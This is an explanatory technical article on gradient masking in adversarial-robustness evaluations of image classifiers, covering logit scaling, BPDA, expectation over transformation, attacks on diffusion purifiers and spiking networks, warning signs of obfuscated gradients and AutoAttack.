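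Lowering a sigmoid's gain is the same as raising its temperature, so this experiment is the closest measured precedent for restoring the temperature in Tuna and colleagues' networks. However, the saturated units here were inside the network. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that the attack would succeed on Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks.

### Making the logits larger

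GAIRAT is a form of adversarial training meant to concentrate on images near a decision boundary. It counts how many PGD steps an attack needs to change each training image's predicted label, and gives more weight to images that need fewer steps. Attacking the trained model with 200 small PGD steps instead of 20 hardly reduced its measured robustness, which seemed to confirm the 20-step result.

Hitaj and colleagues scaled the logits by factors from 0.01 to 100 and found that the attack was strongest at 10. This is surprising because attackers usually divide the logits of a network that masks its gradients. Multiplying the logits by 10 weakened the attack on two related networks. Measured accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 46.73% to 52.61% for ordinary adversarial training, and from 46.79% to 68.63% for a variant called friendly adversarial training.

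Hitaj and colleagues say scaling the logits restores a stronger gradient. But a sign step ignores the gradient's size, and multiplying the logits brings softmax closer to saturation. A better explanation may be that GAIRAT's logits are too close together, so cross-entropy spreads its weight over many wrong classes. Multiplying the logits by 10 would concentrate that weight on the nearest wrong class. If so, the margin loss should work about as well as scaling. Hitaj and colleagues left testing with DLR and AutoAttack for future work.

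GAIRAT was still about 43% accurate under the adapted attack, slightly below the 46% of ordinary adversarial training. Other researchers have since used logit scaling to test their own defences, as in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022).

### A new training loss and a mismatched attack

One of the thirteen defences, by Pang and colleagues, replaces cross-entropy during training. The network turns an image into a list of features, g(x), and each class i has a fixed centre, μ_i. Training pulls an image's features towards its own class's centre, and the classifier picks the class with the nearest centre. To attack it with cross-entropy, the designers treated the negative distances as logits:

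z_i = −‖g(x) − μ_i‖

Tramèr and colleagues began by printing these values. The largest was usually near 0 and the others were near −200, which reminded them of defensive distillation. A gap of 200 is enough to make every entry of the cross-entropy gradient underflow in single precision. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered the robust accuracy from 24% to 18%, so saturation was only part of the problem.

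The remaining obstacle was probably the direction of the attack. All nine wrong classes had logits near −200, so after the division they still had similar weights. Cross-entropy would then pull the features towards nine centres at once, without bringing them close to any one centre.

Tramèr and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with the squared distance to one wrong centre:

L_i = ‖g(x) − μ_i‖²

They minimised this for each wrong class in turn, as MultiTargeted does. When L_i is close to zero, class i must have the nearest centre, so the classifier's own rule selects class i. The attack reduced accuracy to under 0.5%. They left open whether the margin loss would do equally well.

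### Error-correcting codes and a removable sigmoid

Verma and Swami's defence gives each class a codeword, a list of zeros and ones, and trains a separate binary classifier for each position. Each classifier ends in a sigmoid, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The defence compares the outputs with the codewords and chooses the class whose codeword is closest. An attacker has to change the outputs of several classifiers at once, and Verma and Swami hoped that this would be difficult because the classifiers are trained on different tasks.

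In the designers' own results, the defence still had an accuracy of nearly 40% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5. With that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then do better than chance, which is 10%. The designers interpreted the falling accuracy as evidence of real robustness and did not notice that it should have fallen much further.

Tramèr and colleagues traced the cause to a numerically unstable sequence of operations in the code. After the sigmoids, the software took a logarithm, applied softmax and then took another logarithm to compute the cross-entropy loss. When they removed the sigmoids and the first logarithm and replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss, accuracy fell from 57% to below 20%.

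A more thorough search brought accuracy down the rest of the way, to under 5%. It targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points and kept any adversarial example that appeared during a run, even if the final image was classified correctly.

Of the five attacked networks in the table, this one most resembles Tuna and colleagues' design, because the attacker could remove a saturating function from the output. Two years before the tanh defence was published, Tramèr and colleagues also described a hypothetical defence that adds a layer after the logits to round them very finely. The layer's gradient would be zero or undefined, but an attacker could delete the layer and succeed.

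### Finding the changed link and choosing a loss

Nearly all the designers of the thirteen defences had tried some form of adaptive attack. However, they had often reused an attack that had broken another defence, without considering how their own defence differed. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the earlier evaluations did not need better tools, since their own attacks used only known techniques.

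An evaluator can quickly check whether the output layer is blocking the gradient by looking at the logits. In Tuna and colleagues' tanh network, the outputs would be almost exactly 1 and −1, and the top probability would be 0.451 on image after image. An ordinary network's logits and probabilities would vary, which suggests that the tanh causes this pattern. The values before the tanh would show that the network still computes useful logits.

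An attacker can also use the code to find which part of a complicated defence matters. One of the thirteen defences calculates four terms for each class and combines them into a score, with random sampling at several points. Tramèr and colleagues compared the terms and found that only one differed much between classes. Running PGD on that term alone, with more random samples to reduce the noise, brought the classifier's accuracy below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

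The attacker then needs a loss that matches the classifier's decision. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent when a higher value always means a stronger attack. For the tanh network, the margin between the raw logits has the right sign whenever the label is wrong, because tanh preserves the order of the logits, but cross-entropy on the tanh outputs is too flat for a gradient search.

A defence may make more than one decision, and the loss has to account for all of them. Another of the thirteen defences rejects an image if adding random noise changes its logits too much. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks at ε = 8/255. Standard PGD makes the classifier unusually confident in the wrong label, which this detector flags, while attacks that stop just across the boundary produce images whose labels change easily under noise.

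Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image from another class and minimised the squared difference between its logits and those of the attacked image. The classifier misclassified all the resulting images, and the detector caught 17% of them with one source of noise and 10% with ten. Averaging this loss over random noise reduced the detection rate to zero.

Tramèr and colleagues also argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* by asking language models to break defences, given the defences' code. They counted a defence as broken if an attack cut its accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy. The best single agent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of 51 implementations of published defences. In a later version of the paper, several agents together broke 37%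 of the published defences and 87% of a set rewritten as exercises.

The best agent in Carlini and colleagues' tests reduced the accuracy of the error-correcting codes only to 62.9%, whereas human attackers had reduced it to less than 5%. The agents often failed to get a gradient because they couldn't make the defence differentiable. When they got a gradient that pointed in a useless direction, they never found the right correction. These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate what current agents can do.

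## What can the attacker do when a layer has no usable derivative?

An attacker can bypass a saturated output function by starting the backward pass at the raw logits. Other defences put a layer with no usable derivative in front of the network or inside it, where changing the loss doesn't help. The attacker then has to replace that layer's derivative, average it, or search somewhere the layer has no effect.

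### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows necessarily from the way a defence works. They describe three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step without a useful derivative or a numerically unstable one. Thermometer encoding, by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the column of a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the pixel usually changes none of the digits.
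- Stochastic gradients differ from run to run, because the defence makes random choices. Xie and colleagues' defence resizes a 299 by 299 photograph to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then adds a random border of zeros to bring it to 331.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation. PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, uses a generative model to replace the image with a more probable one nearby, which takes many runs of a network.

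Over a long chain of steps, the slope can become too small or too large for single precision to represent. If each of 1,000 steps multiplies the slope by 0.9, the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, which rounds to zero. If the factor is 1.1, the result is about 2 × 10⁴¹, which overflows.

### A smooth substitute on the backward pass

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest quarter before the worked classifier sees it:

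g(x) = round(4x) / 4

The slope of g is zero everywhere except at the jumps (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875), where it doesn't exist. The grey image stays at 0.5 in every pixel, so its logits are still 2, 1.5 and 0. But the input gradient is now zero, so a sign step doesn't change the image at any budget.

Athalye and colleagues' answer is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real layer g on the forward pass. On the backward pass, the attacker uses the Jacobian J_s of a smooth function s that behaves roughly like g:

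Exact: ∇_x L = J_gᵀ ∇_u L(u), at u = g(x)

BPDA: ∇_x L ≈ J_sᵀ ∇_u L(u), at u = g(x)

Rounding leaves each pixel close to its old value, so the obvious substitute is s(x) = x. Its Jacobian is the identity, which passes the signal through unchanged. This special case is older and is called the straight-through estimator. The grey image then has its usual gradient. A sign step with ε = 0.15 gives (0.35, 0.65, 0.35, 0.35), which the defence rounds to (0.25, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25). The logits are 1, 1.75 and 0, so the label is B.

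An attack with steps of 0.05 reaches the same image in three steps. The first two change nothing after rounding, so the loss stays at 0.555, but the substitute derivative keeps giving the same direction until the pixels cross a jump in the rounding function. An attack that kept only steps that raised the loss would never leave the starting point.

The real layer has to stay on the forward pass. An attacker who left out the rounding and looked for the smallest successful perturbation would stop just above 0.1, where the undefended classifier switches to B, but the defence would round that image back to grey. Athalye and colleagues report that using the substitute on both passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

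Rounding slightly raises or lowers the true distance to the boundary, depending on the image. For the grey image, the distance rises from 0.1 to 0.125. For the image (0.38, 0.5, 0.38, 0.38), it falls from 0.028 to 0.005, because two pixels that matter have values just above a jump in the rounding function.

The substitute can be crude. For level k of an l-level thermometer code, Athalye and colleagues used

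τ̂_k(x) = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

This has a slope of 1 for the levels that are already on and 0 for the rest, so the gradient carries no information about switching on the next level. (They write the real code as τ̂ rounded down, but that would give zeros almost everywhere. Rounding up gives the right digits.) The attack still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1% at ε = 0.015, whereas the designers' own attack had left it at 50% with twice that ε. Because BPDA's gradients are approximate, it often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

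### Averaging over random draws

An attacker who faces a randomised defence knows which random choices are possible but not which one the defence will make. A perturbation that works for one draw may fail on the next. The sensible target is therefore the average loss over all the draws, and its gradient is the average of the gradients:

∇_x E_t[L(t(x))] = E_t[∇_x L(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σ_i ∇_x L(t_i(x))

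Here t is the random transformation, E_t is the average over its possible values, and t_1 to t_k are k random draws. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

Suppose the defence resets one of the worked classifier's four pixels, chosen at random, to 0.5. If the attacker computes a single gradient while x_1 is reset, the slope for x_1 is zero. A sign step with ε = 0.2 then gives (0.5, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3). This image fools the classifier if the defence next resets x_1 or x_3, but not if it resets x_2 or x_4. The average of the four possible gradients is (−0.581, 0.522, −0.059, −0.378), which has the same signs as the gradient without the defence. Its sign step gives (0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3), which the classifier labels B whichever pixel the defence resets.

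Averaging k draws takes k forward and backward passes at every step. With ten draws, a 100-step attack on one image takes about as much compute as classifying 2,000 images. The random error in the average shrinks with the square root of k, so halving it takes four times as many draws. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) measured this error in *DiffBreak* for a defence that adds noise to CIFAR-10 images. The error kept falling until about 64 draws, while most earlier attacks on such defences had used 10 to 20.

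Xie and colleagues considered attacks on a small fixed set of resizing patterns. The strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack on many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the attack overfitted to the fixed set. By drawing new patterns at each step, they reduced accuracy to zero at ε = 0.031, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

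### Searching where the layer does nothing

Some defences run a long optimisation loop g that moves each image to the nearest "natural" one. Differentiating through the loop may be possible in principle but give a gradient that vanishes or explodes. Reparameterisation avoids the loop by searching only among images that it leaves alone. The attacker finds a differentiable function h whose outputs are all natural in this sense:

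x = h(z), with g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The defended classifier's output then equals f(h(z)), where f is the classifier without the defense, and the attacker can follow the gradient with respect to z. The image h(z) must still be within ε of the original.

In the worked example, suppose the loop moves every image to the nearest one with x_1 + x_2 = 1. The attacker can write

h(s, x_3, x_4) = (0.5 − s, 0.5 + s, x_3, x_4)

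The margin between A and B is then x_4 − 4s, which has a slope of 1 in x_4 and −4 in s. Setting s to 0.15 and x_4 to 0.35 gives a margin of −0.25. The loop does not change this image because the image's first two pixels already sum to 1.

Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, is a defence of this type. It replaces an MNIST digit with the closest image that a generator network G can produce, so the natural choice is h = G. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among G's outputs, which would always defeat a version of the defence that found the closest image perfectly. But the actual defence searches by gradient descent and doesn't always return G's outputs unchanged, so these examples often failed against it. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images.

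### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested these answers on the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They took the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and attacked each under the threat model in its own paper. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients:

| Defence | Data | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
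| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighbours | CIFAR-10 | High-confidence adversarial examples | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | EOT | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | BPDA | 55% |

They count the first six as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. PixelDefend's designers had reported 46% accuracy at the same budget. The input transformations included JPEG compression and reduced colour depth, for which the identity was a good enough substitute. The strongest transformation had kept over 60% accuracy in its designers' tests. The attack on the neighbour detector needed no gradient repair, because the detector missed high-confidence adversarial examples made on the undefended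 classifier.

The two defences that didn't obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and the attackers could not push accuracy below what its designers had claimed. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made it less robust. The designers measured 80% accuracy for the combination, but BPDA reduced it to 30%. Athalye and colleagues explain that the network had trained against an attack too weak to prepare it for a stronger one.

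The nine papers show that defences could pass peer review with serious evaluations and still fall to attacks that needed only a different derivative. Because they all come from one conference, they can't show how common the problem is today. One successful attack is enough to refute a defence's claim, so the results for the broken defences are firmer than those for the survivors, which might still fall to an attack nobody has tried.

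### Purifying images with a diffusion model

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, a defence that applies PixelDefend's idea with a much better generative model. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images step by step. DiffPure adds random noise to the incoming image to drown out the perturbation, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise has to stay moderate, or it would erase the object as well.

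On CIFAR-10, the denoising takes 100 steps. Each has a derivative, but ordinary backpropagation would have to keep the intermediate values of 100 runs of a large network in memory. The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method instead, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards but gives only an approximate gradient. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) replaced the 100 steps with 20 larger ones during the attack, so that backpropagation would fit in memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) processed the chain of steps one segment at a time.

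Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, compute the exact gradient by checkpointing. The forward pass saves only the image and the random noise at each denoising step, and the backward pass reruns the steps one at a time. In their timing test, the recomputation doubled the running time while the graphics processor's memory use stayed constant. The accuracy of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 depends heavily on the gradient:

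| Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA with the identity | 86.08% |
| Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| Exact | 42.75% |

The adjoint figure comes from the DiffPure paper, which used different test images and purified each image once, so it is only loosely comparable with the other two. Du and colleagues measured those two on the same 510 images, purifying each image 50 times. The classifier and purifier were also the same, so the 43-point gap comes from the attack.

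Such attacks take so much computation that evaluators are tempted to stop early. With 100 attack steps and 20 draws per step, each image needs 200,000 denoising steps on the forward passes alone. *ADBM* (2024) criticises one earlier checkpointing attack for using too few steps or draws.

### Exact gradients with mistakes in them

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the second run of each step matches the first. Kassis and colleagues inspected earlier attack code and found several ways in which it did not:

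- A popular software library stores the time at each denoising step in a slightly different number format from the one used in the recomputation. The tiny differences add up, and after 100 steps the error was as large as the gradient itself.
- Some purifiers use the incoming image as a guide at every step, so its pixels affect the loss by a second route. The earlier code left this route out of the sum.
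- The code for one attack ran the purifier with small steps and then computed slopes for larger ones.

The missing gradient path matters most for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as a guide. The guidance is itself a gradient, which differentiation software treats as a constant by default. Its designers therefore had no meaningful gradient to use in their attack, and they reported a robust accuracy of 92.67% on CIFAR-10. With the path restored, accuracy fell to 25.78% when the defence purified each image 128 times and took a majority vote, and to 2.73% when one wrong answer in 128 counted as a failure.

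The second criterion is strict. If each purification of an image had a 99% chance of giving the right label, all 128 would be right only 28% of the time. This criterion fits an attacker who can resubmit the same image until it gets through, such as a spammer, but it mixes the effect of better gradients with the effect of more attempts. The test on DiffPure with a single purification best isolates the effect of the gradients. In that test, accuracy fell to 48.05%, from 62.11% in an earlier evaluation.

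Kassis and colleagues also compared gradients on DiffPure with ten purifications of each image:

| Gradient | All ten right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| "Exact", earlier code | 36.91% | Not reported |
| Exact, corrected code | 17.19% | 39.45% |

The faulty "exact" gradient did slightly worse than the crude substitute, although the earlier code also used plain PGD, while Kassis and colleagues used AutoAttack. With the gradient corrected, the purifier still keeps about 39% accuracy under a majority vote, so it provides some real robustness at this budget.

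Mistakes can also make a defence look weaker than it is. DiffAttack reported that its attack left a DiffPure-type defence with 46.88% accuracy. Du and colleagues reran the attack, purified each saved image 50 times, and got 61.57%. Purification is random, so an attack that stops at the first wrong answer may have found an unlucky draw instead of a reliable adversarial example.

Researchers disagree about whether averaging is the right target here. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that gradients from different draws can conflict, and that an attack should concentrate on the draws that are easiest to exploit. Kassis and colleagues reply that correct gradients make this unnecessary. With their code, the selective attack did barely better than plain averaging against a majority vote on DiffPure, and clearly worse on a guided purifier. But after the selective attack, only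 26 of 256 DiffPure images were still classified correctly all ten times, compared with 44 after plain averaging. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance. The differences may also reflect the attacker's goal, since an attacker who needs only one success can ignore the difficult draws.

### When a substitute misleads

BPDA broke thermometer encoding and barely dented DiffPure. Whether it works depends on how the real layer responds to the step that the substitute suggests. Let v be the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. The attacker moves the pixels along J_sᵀv. If the layer responds to a step of that size roughly as a matrix M would, the loss changes in proportion to

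vᵀ M J_sᵀ v

The substitute helps when this number is positive. Rounding has a derivative of zero, but it behaves much like the identity over a step large enough to cross a jump. M is therefore close to the identity, and the number is positive.

Suppose instead that the defence swaps x_2 and x_3 before rounding, and that the classifier expects them in that order. If the attacker substitutes the identity for the whole defence, the attack on the grey image brightens x_2 and darkens x_3, as before. After the swap and the rounding, the classifier receives (0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 0.25), and A wins by 1.5 to 1.25. If the attacker keeps the exact derivative of the swap and replaces only that of the rounding, the attack brightens x_3 instead, and B wins by 1.75 to 1.

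*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives the same explanation for real purifiers. JPEG compression and blurring barely change an image, so the identity is a fair substitute, but a diffusion purifier makes structured changes even to clean images. Training a better substitute doesn't necessarily help. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a trained network replaced a diffusion purifier on the backward pass but produced no useful gradients. Accuracy on 100 attacked images was 69%, slightly above the accuracy without an attack.

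Exact differentiation can fail too, and a defence based on an energy function U shows how. U is a network that gives natural images low values, and the defence repeats this update 1,500 times:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ᵏ⁾ − (η²/2) ∇U(x⁽ᵏ⁾) + η z_k

Here η sets the step size and z_k is random noise. The Jacobian of one update is the identity minus η²/2 times the second derivatives of U. If U consists of linear layers and ReLU-type units, those second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the exact Jacobian is the identity and the exact attack is the same as BPDA.

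This probably explains why Du and colleagues trained a version of the defence with smooth units before they attacked it. That version's accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under an attack using exact gradients. The designers had reported 54.90% for the original, also under BPDA. The original's accuracy under a better attack is still unknown, but an attacker could try using the smooth version as a substitute for the original.

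Recent evaluations use substitutes only for layers without a usable derivative. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers on screenshots of web pages for AI agents, differentiates exactly through every denoising step and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression. Even with good gradients, an attack can still be too short. Extending the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by a further 15 points, though on only 20 pages.

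### Networks that cannot train without a substitute

Spiking neural networks imitate biological neurons and can save energy on special hardware. Each neuron accumulates its inputs over several time steps in a value V, and sends out a 1 when V exceeds a threshold and a 0 otherwise. The slope of this output is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so even the designers need a substitute to train the network. A common choice, with u for the distance of V from the threshold, is

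s′(u) = α / (2[1 + (παu/2)²])

The constant α sets how sharp the smooth approximation is. A large α makes it follow the real jump closely but brings the slope close to zero for most neurons. With α = 2, the slope is 1 at the threshold and 0.29 at a distance of 0.5. With α = 20, the slopes at those points are 10 and 0.04. The backward pass multiplies such slopes across many layers.

Attackers have usually reused the substitute derivative from training. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that this can give a false sense of security, and runs each attack with several substitutes until one succeeds. Some spiking networks learn without backpropagation and use random matrices to carry the error signal. For these, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) finds that the training signal can be useless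 for attacks, and computes the gradient on a surrogate model.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, adjust the sharpness separately for each neuron, time step and image as the attack proceeds:

α = ω / (running average of |u|)

A neuron that stays close to its threshold gets a sharp, accurate substitute derivative, while a neuron that stays far from it gets a flatter one that still passes a signal. The constant ω sets the balance between keeping the gradient accurate and keeping it from vanishing. The same work also introduces a version of PGD that takes smaller steps for pixels whose gradients are erratic.

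On an adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, their version of PGD succeeded 75.11% of the time with the training substitute. The best fixed sharpness α raised this to 84.04%, and the adaptive rule raised it to 88.44%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from choosing a better fixed value, which any evaluator could do.

The difference was greatest for a network of parallel spiking neurons, which process all the time steps at once. Auto-PGD with the training substitute succeeded 78.49% of the time, and the full new attack succeeded 98.56% of the time. Wang, Zhao and colleagues don't say whether these rates include images that the network already misclassified, so robust accuracy was somewhere between 17% and 22% under Auto-PGD and about 1% under the new attack.

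When the network encoded its input as random spikes, an attack that also uses the neurons' firing rates slightly outperformed the adaptive rule, succeeding 63.60% of the time compared with 62.84%. That attack succeeded only 43.43% of the time on the parallel neurons, which don't behave like the neuron model it is based on. Success rates were also still rising slowly after 1,000 steps, while attacks in earlier work on spiking networks had often stopped at ten.

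## How can an evaluator tell a hidden gradient from real robustness?

When an attack fails, either the budget contains no adversarial example or the attack has missed one. The gradient at the original image can't show which, because it describes only very small changes. An image x is robust at budget ε if the margin m stays positive for every perturbation the attacker may use:

m(x + δ) > 0 for every δ with |δ_i| ≤ ε

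### When a flat function is a robust one

The four-pixel classifier from the worked example shows why the size of the gradient is a poor guide to robustness. Multiplying its logits by 1,000 reduces the computed gradient to zero, but the grey image still has an adversarial example at ε = 0.15. Adding 0.5 to A's logit removes that adversarial example but shrinks the loss gradient by only 27% at every pixel.

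Flatness does protect an image if the margin is flat throughout the budget. If the absolute slopes of the margin add up to at most K at every image within the budget, the margin can fall by at most εK, so the image is robust whenever m is greater than εK.

In a deep network, the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the gradient elsewhere. A defence with a mathematical proof calculates a bound that holds for every perturbation within the budget, whereas an attack can find counterexamples but can't prove that none exist. The accuracy that remains after an attack is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy.

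### Adversarial training

Adversarial training tries to move the decision boundary away from the images and leaves every link from the loss to the pixels intact. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to each training image and its one-step adversarial version:

0.5 L(x, y) + 0.5 L(x + ε · sign(∇_x L), y)

For a linear classifier with two classes, the attack lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. The loss on the attacked image is then

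ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m))

While ε‖w‖₁ exceeds the margin m, scaling up the logits raises the loss on the attacked image. Training therefore has to increase the margin relative to the weights, which moves the boundary further from the image. Once the attacked image is on the correct side of the boundary, larger logits lower the loss again, so even an adversarially trained network can become very confident.

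Adversarial training cut a maxout network's error under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error on clean MNIST images also fell, from 0.94% to an average of 0.78%, after the researchers enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Adversarial examples made on a normally trained network raised the adversarially trained network's error to 19.6%, slightly more than examples made with its own gradient. An attacker who has the network's weights should do better than one who doesn't, so this small gap may be an early sign of gradient masking.

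Training on one-step attacks can cause masking because it uses only one perturbed version of each image. A network can lower its training loss by changing its output near that version alone. The hidden unit u from the earlier example, which adds 20 × max(0, x_2 − 0.62) to A's logit, has this effect. At ε = 0.15, it lowers the loss on the one-step image from 0.93 to 0.61, but the nearby image (0.35, 0.60, 0.35, 0.35) still fools the classifier. Because the network learns this masking during training, Athalye and colleagues don't count it as an obfuscated gradient.

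Iterative attacks make the shortcut harder to learn because they recompute the gradient at each step and can follow a curved loss surface. Cascade adversarial training, a defence from 2018, saved computation by mixing one-step examples with iterative ones made in advance on another network. Its accuracy under attack was about 15% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.015, whereas Athalye and colleagues reported over 70% for adversarial training with PGD at the same ε.

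Under attacks of about 8/255, a PGD-trained network kept 47% accuracy in 2018, and Al-Najjar and Jelasity's robust CIFAR-10 network kept 67.29% in 2026. Training against ℓ∞ attacks gives only limited protection against other kinds of perturbation.

Even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, can mask gradients with some choices of batch size, learning rate and the weight on its robustness term. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review combined with testing software, reports this finding from Li and colleagues.

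### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five patterns that suggest an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

| Warning sign | Reason for suspicion |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative attacks | An iterative attack should be stronger, so it has probably become stuck |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, and more |
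| An attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds less than 100% of the time | The attacker could replace the image with any other |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none | A directed search of the same budget should do better than chance |
| A larger budget barely raises the success rate | The larger budget includes every perturbation in the smaller one |

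The worked classifier with its logits multiplied by 1,000 shows four of these signs. An attack that follows the cross-entropy gradient from the grey image returns the image unchanged at every budget, so neither a larger budget nor an unlimited one helps. An adversarial example made on the original classifier also succeeds on the scaled one. Random sampling works too, because 2.4% of the images within ε = 0.15 have the label B, and 100 random tries have a 91% chance of finding at least one. The remaining sign, a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, is absent because both fail completely.

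Random sampling is this effective only because the image has four pixels. For real images, Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 points or more. Finding no adversarial example among them is still only weak evidence of robustness.

A defence can also mask its gradient without showing any of these signs, because the checklist compares attacks with one another and all of them may be too weak. If the defence makes the gradient poor but not useless, extra steps and larger budgets will still help, and a white-box attack may still beat a weak black-box one. The results will then look normal even though the attacks miss many adversarial examples.

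Researchers nevertheless began to treat the checklist as a sufficient test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic et al., 2022) presents a counterexample from defences that inject random noise into the network, and concludes that a defence can pass the test even if its apparent robustness comes mainly from obfuscated gradients.

### Searching without the defence's gradient

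An evaluator can check a gradient attack by searching for adversarial images without using the defended classifier's gradient. The simplest way is to train an ordinary network on the same data, attack it with its own gradient, and test the resulting images on the defended classifier. This worked against defensive distillation. If the images don't fool the defended classifier, however, the two networks may just have different weaknesses.

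Finite differences estimate the gradient from the classifier's outputs. The attacker adds small random perturbations and measures how much a score f changes:

∇f(x) ≈ (1/k) Σ_i [(f(x + μu_i) − f(x)) / μ] u_i

Here u_1 to u_k are random directions and μ sets the size of the test step. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the directions are normally distributed, the estimate is on average the gradient of a blurred version of f.

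The blurring helps with functions that jump. In the worked classifier that rounds pixels to the nearest quarter, darkening x_1 by 0.01 changes nothing, but darkening it by 0.15 moves the rounded pixel from 0.5 to 0.25 and lowers the margin by 0.5. A large enough test step can therefore detect a slope that doesn't show up in the derivative.

The score must also not saturate. If the logits are multiplied by 1,000, A's probability rounds to 1 both before and after a small change, so the finite difference is zero. The margin between the logits still changes, so the evaluator should measure the margin instead.

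Square Attack, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, doesn't estimate a gradient at all. For an ℓ∞ budget, it works as follows:

1. Start by shifting every pixel value up or down by ε, in random vertical stripes.
2. Choose a square at a random position. The squares are large at first and shrink as the attack proceeds.
3. Within the square, choose a random direction for each colour channel and set its values to ε above or below the original.
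4. Run the classifier on the new image. Keep the change if the margin falls, and otherwise undo it.
5. Repeat until the label is wrong or the attack has used all its queries.

If Square Attack starts with squares that cover 5% of a CIFAR-10 image, it first changes blocks of about 7 by 7 pixels. It keeps almost every value at the edge of its allowed range, where the best attack on a linear function always lies. It can cross flat regions and jumps, but it needs many more runs of the network than a gradient attack with a good gradient. If Square Attack succeeds on images that survived a strong white-box attack, the evaluator should suspect the gradient. If it fails, that is much weaker evidence that the gradient is reliable.

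### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined gradient attacks with Square Attack to make AutoAttack, which needs no tuning for each new defence. It has four parts:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, run once.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, run against nine wrong classes.
- A targeted version of the FAB attack, which looks for the nearest boundary, also run against nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, run once with 5,000 queries.

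Each gradient run takes 100 steps, and an image counts as robust only if every run fails. When one run fails, another may still succeed. Very large logits, for example, can stop only the first run.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. Some of the designers whose figures fell had tried to follow published evaluation guidelines. AutoAttack's fixed settings also make defences easier to compare, because the result depends less on how hard each designer tried to break their own work.

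But AutoAttack's fixed settings cannot adapt to a defence. Three of its four parts differentiate the classifier as it stands, so a rounding layer can stop all three and leave only Square Attack working. An evaluator still has to choose a substitute derivative or average over a defence's random choices. Some networks also resist AutoAttack for other reasons. Talluri reports that Margin Decomposition, which attacks the terms of the margin loss separately, beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

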